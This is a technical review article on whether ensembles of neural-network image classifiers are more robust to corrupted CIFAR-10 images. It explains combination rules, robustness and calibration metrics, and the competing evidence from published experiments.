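# Ensembles of classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

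## Ensembles, CIFAR-10-C and how robustness is scored

An ensemble is a set of trained classifiers with a rule for merging their predictions into one. People build ensembles because the merged prediction is usually right more often than a typical member's. It is less obvious how ensembles perform when the test images are noisy, blurred or otherwise damaged in ways the training images were not. Much of the research on that question uses one small benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, which applies fifteen kinds of artificial damage, at five strengths each, to the test images of an older dataset, CIFAR-10.

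Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap (pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks). The training set has 50,000 images and the test set 10,000, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Networks train quickly on images this small. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained an ordinary 18-layer network in about fifteen minutes on one graphics card and an ensemble of four in an hour and a quarter. This speed is probably part of why ensemble researchers, who need dozens of networks, keep using CIFAR-10.

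A classifier for this dataset turns an image into ten numbers. The last layer of a neural network outputs ten unbounded scores, called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, and a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the network's confidence.

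### Combining the members

The usual way to merge $M$ members is to average their probabilities class by class, then predict the class with the highest average:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_k^{(i)}$$

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, remark that this is far more common than averaging logits, so it is the safe assumption when authors don't specify a rule. Averaging logits means taking the mean of the raw scores and applying the softmax once, at the end. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) works through the algebra: the result ranks the classes exactly as a geometric mean of the members' probabilities would,

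$$\tilde p_k \propto \Big( \prod_{i=1}^{M} p_k^{(i)} \Big)^{1/M}$$

A majority vote discards the probabilities altogether. One counts how many members rank each class first, and the class with the highest count wins.

Majority voting, probability averaging and logit averaging can disagree. For example, three members might assign probability only to cat and dog for an image. If two give cat a probability of 0.6 and the third gives it 0.1, the majority vote is cat. But the average probability of cat is 0.43, so probability averaging returns dog, as does logit averaging. If the members instead give cat probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01, the average rises to 0.54 and probability averaging also returns cat. Logit averaging still returns dog, with a probability of about 0.65, because the single near-zero factor makes the product of the cat probabilities small.

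Which average works better seems to depend on the data and on the members. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) argues for averaging probabilities, because raw scores from different networks can differ in magnitude, which gives a network with large logits too much weight. That is plausible for mixed architectures, but *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports the opposite for ensembles of separate sound and video classifiers. Logit averaging gave the highest accuracy at every size from two members to eight, and plain probability averaging gave the lowest. Rescaling each member's confidence before averaging the probabilities narrowed the gap, which suggests that mismatched scales hurt probability averaging too. This audio-visual result may not hold for corrupted photographs, but it shows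 that the choice of average can affect accuracy.

Ensembles also differ in how they are built. The networks in a deep ensemble share an architecture and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. A heterogeneous ensemble mixes architectures or training methods. An implicit ensemble uses one network to approximate several, for example by switching off a random fraction of its units on each of several passes (Monte Carlo dropout) or by rescaling a shared set of weights differently for each member (BatchEnsemble).

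The standard method for building deep ensembles comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They recommended five members by default and trained each on the full training set. They also tried bagging, the older practice of giving each member its own random resample of the data, and found that it made performance worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and deep networks typically do better with more data. The standard method is simple but needs many parameters. The four-member deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained has 44.7 million, while their four-member BatchEnsemble has 11.2 million, barely more than a single network.

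### The corrupted test set

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C, to measure average-case robustness. This is robustness to the ordinary damage that cameras, weather and file formats do to pictures, rather than to the worst small distortion an adversary could devise for a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote fifteen corruption functions in four families, each with five levels of severity, and made ImageNet-C by applying them to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also wrote one extra corruption for each family.

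| Family | Standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruption types have a physical cause. Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light, impulse noise imitates bit errors, and zoom blur imitates a camera moving toward its subject. The damage can be negligible at severity 1 and can ruin the image at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within each type where they could, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

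The four extra types give researchers something to tune on other than the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur does not make it cope with other blurs, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would be weak evidence that the network can handle new distortions. Researchers may train on any other data, and may use standard data augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, or distortions from outside the benchmark such as uniform noise.

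Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), for example, kept to the rule in *AugMix*, a paper on a data-augmentation method. They removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image) from an existing set of image operations because these overlapped with the benchmark. They also added no noise or blur.

The official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), stores each corruption type in one file, which contains the 10,000 test images at each of five severities, in order from 1 to 5. Each file therefore holds 50,000 images, and the fifteen types total 750,000. This total somewhat overstates the benchmark's variety, because it counts 75 corrupted copies of each of the 10,000 photographs.

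The download also includes the extra types, making 19 files in all, as shown in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar*, pytorch-ood's loader for the dataset. Papers use different subsets. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 16 types, giving 80 combinations of type and severity. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) uses the standard 15, on the 100-class version of the benchmark. This choice alone can cause a small difference between two papers' averages. Averaging over all 19 files would also include the tuning types in the test score, which is a problem if anyone tuned on them.

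### From errors to one number

Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ for its error rate on the undamaged test set. Clean accuracy is $1 - E_{\text{clean}}$. Corrupted accuracy is one minus the mean of the 75 error rates:

$$A_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \frac{1}{75} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}$$

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich did something more elaborate. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does), so they divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick. The corruption error for type $c$ is

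$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is its average over the fifteen types:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

An mCE of 100% is AlexNet's own score. The relative corruption error compares how much the errors increase, rather than how many there are:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left( E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}} \right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left( E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}} \right)}$$

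Its average over the fifteen types is the relative mCE.

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong, and 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of foggy ones at the five severities. The baseline gets 20% of clean images wrong, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy ones. The classifier's fog error rates sum to 100 and the baseline's to 250, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 40%, although its average accuracy under fog is 80%. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error at every severity before summing. This leaves 75 for the classifier and 150 for the baseline, a ratio of 50%, which means fog raises the classifier's error rate half as much as the baseline's.

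mCE and relative mCE can rank real networks differently. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, while AlexNet, the baseline, scores 100% on both. ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rises slightly more when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that better accuracy in general explained most of the apparent progress.

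Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually report plain accuracy or error, without normalising by AlexNet's error. Hendrycks and colleagues normalise errors for ImageNet-C but not for CIFAR-10-C. (Their formula for the unnormalised error is a sum over severities, but the numbers they report are averages.) With ResNeXt, the average error was 27.5% after ordinary training and 10.9% after AugMix training, or 72.5% and 89.1% accuracy on corrupted images. The plain average is easier to read, but corruptions that cause many errors can move it more than mild ones do, because they leave more room for improvement.

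Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C also depends on the severity of the corruptions. Zamyatin and colleagues report 55.8% for an ordinary single network, but they tested only at severity 5. This figure can't be compared directly with 72.5%, because the severity, architectures and training all differ.

### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Researchers who study ensembles often care just as much about the probabilities themselves, and they use three further scores to assess them. Lower is better for all three. Let $N$ be the number of test images, $y_n$ the true class of image $n$, and $p_k(x_n)$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for image $n$.

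Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty for giving the true class a low probability:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{y_n}(x_n)$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left( p_k(x_n) - \mathbb{1}[y_n = k] \right)^2$$

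Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ and takes the weighted average of the gap between accuracy and mean confidence within each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{S} \frac{|B_b|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b) \right|$$

NLL heavily penalizes confident mistakes. An image contributes 9.2 if the model gives its true class a probability of 0.0001, but 0.7 if that probability is 0.5, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the average. The Brier score cannot exceed 2 for any image. Ovadia et al. and Lakshminarayanan et al. divide it by the number of classes, but Abe et al. do not, so the same predictions on CIFAR-10 can produce scores that differ by a factor of ten.

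ECE is the easiest of the three to interpret, but also the easiest for a poor classifier to score well on. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier which returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, it would give each class 10% on every image, for an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. ECE therefore means little without accuracy, and it also depends on the choice of bins. With 15 bins of equal width, the ordinary network of Zamyatin and colleagues had an ECE of 0.034 on clean images and 0.323 at severity 5, where its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average.

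Averaging the members' probabilities never gives a worse NLL or Brier score than the members get on average, because both scores are convex, as Abe and colleagues explain. For the Brier score, the gain equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes, so there is no gain when all members give the same probabilities. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves the same guarantee on NLL for logit averaging and for a continuous family of rules between probability and logit averaging. The guarantee fails for more extreme rules, such as taking the smallest probability that any member gives to each class and rescaling. In the paper's experiments with ten-network deep ensembles, neither probability averaging nor logit averaging had the better NLL on every dataset.

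Averaging does not guarantee the same for accuracy. In the earlier example, the three members gave cat probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. If the image does show a cat, two of the three members are right but their average is wrong. Yet the NLL of the average is 0.84, better than the members' mean of 1.11. An ensemble can therefore produce better probabilities on corrupted images without classifying more of them correctly, so a reported improvement in NLL is not evidence by itself that accuracy improved.

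### Three meanings of "more robust"

Part of the disagreement over ensembles is about what robustness means. A classifier can be called more robust if it has higher accuracy on corrupted images, if its accuracy drops less between clean and corrupted images, or if that drop is smaller than its clean accuracy would predict. Researchers call the third effective robustness.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the more accurate model also has the larger drop in accuracy. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, meaning a test set that differs from the training data. Model B scores 90% and 76%. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust because it loses 5 points where B loses 14, but someone who just needs correct labels would pick B, which is one point more accurate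 on the shifted set.

A smaller drop is not the end of the matter either, because the size of the drop tends to vary with clean accuracy even among models that nobody designed for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a trend line to a large number of ordinary models and measure how far a given model $f$ lies above it. In the notation of CIFAR-10-C,

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{corr}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

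where $\beta(x)$ is the corrupted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with clean accuracy $x$. (They also define a "relative robustness", which is simply the gain in shifted accuracy that a modification brings to a model. Despite the name it has nothing to do with relative mCE.)

An invented example shows how the distinction applies to ensembles. A single network scores 94% on clean images and 72% on corrupted ones. Training three more copies and averaging the predictions of all four raises these scores to 95% and 74%. Corrupted accuracy is up by two points, and the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy has shrunk from 22 points to 21. If single networks with 95% clean accuracy typically reach 74% on corrupted images, the ensemble's effective robustness $\rho$ is zero, and a slightly better single network would have done as well. If they typically reach only 73%, $\rho$ is one point.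 Distinguishing these cases requires the clean accuracies as well as the corrupted ones, and enough single networks to draw the trend.

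## The case that ensembles are more robust to corruption

Two copies of a network trained on the same images from different random starting weights usually reach about the same accuracy but misclassify somewhat different images. The case for ensembles is that averaging the members' predictions can correct a mistake that only one of them makes. If noise or blur makes those predictions differ more, averaging can correct more mistakes, so the benefit should persist, and perhaps grow, as the images get worse.

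Part of the case for ensembles is a theorem that holds for any classifiers and any images. Only experiments can show how much separately trained networks disagree, and how much more they disagree on corrupted images.

### What averaging does to the Brier score

The theorem is easiest to see with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Take a single image. Let $p^{(i)}$ be the vector of probabilities from member $i$, $\bar p$ the average of the $M$ members' vectors, and $y$ the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. The member's error splits into its distance from the ensemble and the ensemble's distance from the truth:

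$$p^{(i)} - y = \big(p^{(i)} - \bar p\big) + \big(\bar p - y\big)$$

Taking squared lengths and averaging over the members gives three terms:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| p^{(i)} - y \big\|^2 = \big\| \bar p - y \big\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| p^{(i)} - \bar p \big\|^2 + 2\,(\bar p - y)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(p^{(i)} - \bar p\big)$$

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. On the left is the members' mean Brier score. On the right are the ensemble's Brier score and the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. A variance can't be negative, so the ensemble never scores worse than its members do on average, and its advantage over that average is exactly the variance. (Abe and colleagues give the same identity, but their printed equation subtracts the two scores in the wrong order. Taken literally, it would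 make averaging harmful, which contradicts the inequality printed just before it.)

Suppose there are two classes, and two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true class. The first member's Brier score is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ and the second's is $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.98$, for a mean of 0.50. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.6, so its score is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. Each member's probabilities differ from the average by 0.3 in both classes, so the variance is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. Subtracting this from the mean score of 0.50 gives the ensemble's score of 0.32.

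The first member alone would have scored 0.02, far better than the ensemble. The theorem compares the ensemble with the average member, not the best one, and its guarantee does not extend to accuracy. Comparison with the average member is still useful for deep ensembles, because their members differ only by chance and nobody can predict which will do best on a given image.

The variance doesn't depend on the true label, so one can compute the Brier gain from averaging by measuring how much the members disagree on unlabelled images. If corruption raises the members' variance, the gain rises by the same amount, whatever the images show.

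The identity also gives the return on extra members. For a given image, let $V$ be the variance of the predictions across all the networks that the same training procedure could produce with different random seeds. The variance of $M$ such networks around their own average is, in expectation, slightly smaller, so that

$$\text{expected gain over a single network} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\, V$$

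Two members give half the gain of an infinitely large ensemble, five give 80%, and ten give 90%. An ensemble of any size can remove at most $V$. The remaining error is that of the average network, which comes from the architecture and training data regardless of the seed.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

None of this helps if $V$ is close to zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took their reasoning from older work on random forests, which are ensembles of randomised decision trees. Leo Breiman had shown that a forest's error has an upper bound that depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. A good ensemble therefore needs members that are accurate and not too alike. Tree ensembles usually need added randomness, for example from resampling the data, to make their members differ. Training a neural network can already end in many different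 local optima, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and shuffled data gave enough variety.

CIFAR-10-C didn't exist yet, and they mainly wanted networks to make less confident predictions on inputs unlike the training data. But their work already included an early version of the robustness claim. In a toy problem, they fitted networks to 20 noisy points on the curve $y = x^3$. Combining networks improved the predictions, especially far from the training points, where the data no longer constrain what a network predicts.

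Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan's *Deep Ensembles* (2019) looked for the reason in the loss landscape. One can picture a network's training loss as the height of a surface over all possible settings of its weights, with good solutions at the bottom of valleys. Networks from different seeds end up in separate valleys with high ridges between them, and the solutions there make different predictions. The point about predictions matters more than the ridges, since two networks can have quite different weights and still be the same classifier. (Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing a single prediction.)

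This would explain why deep ensembles tend to beat several methods with stronger theoretical justification. Bayesian methods for neural networks also average over many settings of the weights, but the computationally practical ones, such as Monte Carlo dropout, usually sample around a single solution, so their samples tend to predict similar things. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still gives this as the explanation for the gap in performance. It also notes that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods, although later theorists have connected the two more closely.

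*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa, 2025) offers something like a test of the valley explanation, using a way of building ensembles that takes less computation. Sakai and colleagues trained one parent network for 200 epochs, copied it, added random noise to each copy's weights and retrained the copies for 50 epochs. The ensemble's accuracy on clean images depended strongly on the amount of noise. It did well with a lot of noise, since retraining repaired the damage to the individual networks, but worse with little noise, which Sakai and colleagues attribute to the copies returning to the parent's minimum and making the same predictions again. This fits the valley explanation, although we can't tell from accuracy alone where the copies ended up.

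#### Different cues in the same image

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied which pixels a network needs for its decision. They started from a full CIFAR-10 image and masked one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original prediction. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 out of 1,024.

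These remnants are mostly meaningless to people. Four people who tried to classify a sample of them got 19.2% right on average, against roughly 94% for people looking at whole CIFAR-10 images. A network did as well on the remnants as on the full images, and was slightly more confident, but only if it had guided the masking itself. One ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, correctly classified 94.8% of the remnants made with its own guidance. A second ResNet-18 trained the same way got 25.8% of those remnants right, a ResNet-20 got 29.2%, and VGG16, a network of a different design, got 27.5%.

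Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely on different cues to reach the same answer. An ensemble then uses several of these cues together, and they conjecture that this makes it more accurate. Consistent with this, the smallest subset of pixels sufficient for a confident prediction was larger for an ensemble than for its members. It was also larger for images that a network classified correctly than for images it got wrong, on both CIFAR-10-C and the clean test set.

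Ensembles may be more robust to corruption because noise that ruins the few pixels one network depends on may leave another network's cues intact. This explanation is plausible, but the masking test supports it less strongly than the numbers suggest. The procedure tailors each pixel subset to one network, and an image that is 95% blank is unlike anything the other networks saw in training. A second network may fail on that image and still use the same pixels when the rest of the picture is there. When Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the pixel subsets alone, these networks classified the corresponding test subsets about as accurately as ordinary networks classify full images. The subsets therefore contain real patterns in CIFAR-10 that any of the networks could have learned, and the experiment suggests, but does not quite prove, that each network happens to learn different ones.

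### Better probabilities on damaged images

The most influential evidence on corrupted images comes from a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which compared deep ensembles with other ways of getting trustworthy probabilities from a network. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-20 and ensembles of ten, tuned each method on clean held-out images, and scored it on 80 corrupted versions of the test set.

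Two of the rival methods, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, did well enough to be worth comparing here. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean held-out images. The table gives the quartiles of each method's scores over the 80 corrupted test sets. Lower scores are better, so the 25th percentile represents relatively easy corruptions and the 75th hard ones.

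| Method | Brier, 25th | Brier, median | Brier, 75th | ECE, 25th | ECE, median | ECE, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

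(These Brier scores must be sums over the ten classes, despite the division in the paper's formula, since a score divided by ten could never exceed 0.2.)

The ensemble has the best Brier score in every column. Its advantage over the single network grows from 0.078 at the 25th percentile to 0.126 at the median and 0.175 at the 75th. By the identity above, this advantage should roughly equal the variance of the members' predictions, so the members seem to disagree more than twice as much on the hard corruptions as on the easy ones. This estimate is rough because the quartiles for different methods need not fall on the same corruptions. But Abe and colleagues, who are sceptical of other claims for ensembles, measured the variance directly and found that it tends to be higher on shifted images than on ordinary test images.

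As a share of the single network's score, the gain falls from 32% to 23%. The ensemble removes more error on badly damaged images, but a smaller share of it, because the single network's error is so much larger on those images.

The calibration results are more mixed. At the 25th percentile, temperature scaling and dropout both had lower calibration error than the ensemble, and dropout was still slightly ahead at the median, with 0.034 against 0.037. The ensemble did better on the hard corruptions, where its calibration error was 0.110 and that of the other two was at least 0.174. The usual explanation is that a temperature chosen on clean images stays the same however corrupted the images are, whereas an ensemble's confidence falls whenever its members predict different classes. In a two-class problem, two members that are each 90% confident in opposite answers average to 50%.

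Ovadia and colleagues also found that ensembles had the highest accuracy under corruption, and that doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't produce the same benefit at medium or high severity. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five gave most of the gain, much as the $1 - 1/M$ formula predicts. The ranking was similar on ImageNet, where the median calibration error fell from 0.102 for a single network to 0.032 for an ensemble. The exception was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, did best on rotated and shifted images.

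#### Results since 2025

The pattern has mostly held since 2019, even as networks and training methods have changed. In January 2026 experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, averaging four ResNet-18s cut the NLL from 0.237 to 0.152 on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 2.545 to 1.682 at severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, a gain about ten times as large. The members' disagreement, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero when all members give the same probabilities), rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 on corrupted ones. Averaging also reduced the calibration error at severity 5 from 0.323 to 0.206, though the ensemble was still badly calibrated.

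If the valley explanation is right, methods that explore a single valley should fall further behind ensembles as corruption gets worse. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of the benchmark. Deep ensembles beat both Monte Carlo dropout and the paper's own single-valley method at every severity, and the gap widened at severity 5. The paper proposes one of the losing methods, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased toward ensembles.

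The calibration results are not always this good. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* reports that the calibration error of four-member deep ensembles passed 16% on CIFAR-100-C when the members were wide residual networks trained from scratch. A newer implicit ensemble stayed near 5 or 6% and was also more accurate at every severity. With pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-C, deep ensembles kept their calibration error at about 1 to 2%, while a single model's rose from 4% to 10% as the corruption increased. Whether averaging produces good calibration evidently depends on the networks being averaged.

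### Gains in corrupted accuracy

Carter and colleagues compared single ResNet-18s with an ensemble of five, which averaged logits rather than probabilities. The single networks averaged 95.17% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and 75.08% on CIFAR-10-C, while the ensemble reached 96.07% and 77.00%. The ensemble's gain on corrupted images was 1.92 points, about twice its 0.90-point gain on clean images. It was also much larger than the variation between single networks, whose accuracy on corrupted images had a standard deviation of 0.20 points across five runs.

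The networks' mistakes are far from independent. If five networks each misclassified 4.83% of clean images, as these did, but made independent errors, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.1% of images. At the corrupted error rate of 24.92%, a majority would be wrong on about 10%. The real ensemble's error rates were 3.93% and 23.00%. The members' errors therefore differ enough for averaging to help, but most of their mistakes are shared. Training the networks independently doesn't make their errors independent, because they have the same architecture and training images, and some images are hard to classify.

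Zamyatin and colleagues found a smaller gain at the hardest setting. Their four-member ensemble raised clean accuracy from 94.1% to 95.2%, and accuracy at severity 5 from 55.8% to 57.5%. The 95% confidence intervals at severity 5, from five runs of each method, don't overlap, so the gain is probably real. They write that deep ensembles had the strongest accuracy on all benchmarks, but their table lists Monte Carlo dropout at 57.8% at severity 5, a difference from the ensemble that is well within the error bars.

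Sakai and colleagues report results at each severity level for a ResNet-18 and a standard deep ensemble, apparently of ten members, so we can see how the gain changes with severity. The last column of the table shows the gain as a share of the single network's errors.

| Severity | Single network | Deep ensemble | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.65% | 91.58% | 1.93 | 19% |
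| 1 | 81.35% | 84.06% | 2.71 | 15% |
| 2 | 75.49% | 78.46% | 2.97 | 12% |
| 3 | 70.13% | 73.13% | 3.00 | 10% |
| 4 | 63.79% | 66.48% | 2.69 | 7% |
| 5 | 53.51% | 56.05% | 2.54 | 5% |

The ensemble gains more on corrupted images than on clean ones at every severity, as its advocates would predict. The gain peaks at severity 3 and then declines a little, while the share of errors removed falls with each row of the table. The ensembles of Carter and colleagues and of Zamyatin and colleagues also removed about 19% of the errors on clean images, despite their different sizes and training. On corrupted images, the first removed about 8% of the errors across all severities, and the second removed about 4% at severity 5 alone.

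Whether the benefit of ensembling grows with corruption therefore depends on how one measures it. An ensemble gains more correct labels over a single network on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it only slightly reduces the drop in accuracy that corruption causes. Between clean images and severity 5, Sakai and colleagues' single network lost 36.1 points and their ensemble lost 35.5.

Another comparison in their table may be the paper's best evidence for training members independently. The ensembles of noisy copies were almost as accurate as the standard ensemble on clean images. The version that used uniformly distributed noise reached 91.47%, 0.1 points behind. On corrupted images it trailed by 1.3 to 1.7 points at every severity. Sakai and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly, which is fair if the aim is to save training time. But one would expect a consistently larger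 gap on corrupted images if copies of a single parent share weaknesses that clean images seldom expose. Part of the gap could have another cause, since the copies were also slightly less accurate individually than networks trained from scratch, and the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

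## The case that ensembles gain only what a more accurate model would gain

The ensembles that beat single networks on corrupted images also beat them on clean ones. More accurate networks tend to do better on unfamiliar images, so any improvement in clean accuracy might bring some or all of the gain under corruption. Abe and colleagues made this argument in 2022. Their experiments confirm that an ensemble outperforms its own members on shifted data, but they deny that it outperforms a single network with the same clean accuracy. In their view, ensembling is a convenient way to get a better classifier and offers no particular protection against distribution shift.

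### Fitting a line to single networks

Testing this requires knowing what shifted accuracy to expect from a single network with a given clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues introduced the idea of effective robustness in 2020, and the function $\beta$ in its definition gives this expected accuracy. They estimated $\beta$ for ImageNet from 78 standard networks, out of 204 networks that they tested under 213 conditions. The 78 ranged from AlexNet to much newer designs, yet their clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set. Most techniques for making networks robust didn't lift them above the trend on new photographs. The main exceptions were some networks trained on far more data, such as a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, which was 2.1 points above it.

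Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, drew the same kind of plot for CIFAR-10, with about a thousand classifiers for each of several shifted test sets. Each classifier is one point, with its clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical. Before fitting a straight line, they stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The line is therefore

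$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})$$

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend that is straight in the middle of the range has to bend near the top unless the axes are stretched. The probit scale stretches them, making the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

The fit was tight, with an $R^2$ of 0.995 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.991 on CINIC-10, two test sets of new photographs. Older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours followed the same kind of line as modern networks. On CIFAR-10.2, a similar test set, classifiers trained for less time or on fewer images stayed on the line, with lower accuracy on both the original and the new images.

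An ensemble can be plotted like any other classifier, and its effective robustness is its height above the line. Its members typically lie lower on the line, so even an ensemble with no effective robustness can clearly improve on them.

### Where the ensembles fall

Abe and colleagues started from 137 CIFAR-10 networks that Miller and colleagues had trained, covering 32 architectures. They also trained five networks, with different random seeds, for each of ten architectures, including ResNet-18, VGG-11, two DenseNets and several widened ResNets. They then formed five ensembles of four networks for each of these architectures by leaving out a different network each time.

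The main CIFAR-10 tests behind this argument use new photographs rather than corrupted copies of old ones. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet, shrunk to the same size. CIFAR-10.1 contains new images collected and labelled by repeating the original procedure. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 lose accuracy on both datasets, with a much larger drop on CINIC-10.

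The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. For example, an ensemble of ResNet-18s scored 94.26% on clean images and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth, scored 94.28% and 86.26%. When the clean accuracies match less closely, the ensemble sometimes does better than the single network and sometimes worse. On CINIC-10, an ensemble of GoogLeNets scored higher than a single WideResNet-18-2 (69.10% against 68.59%), although the ensemble's clean accuracy was 0.25 points lower. An ensemble of VGG-11s, with clean accuracy 0.24 points below that of the GoogLeNet ensemble, scored 67.88%.

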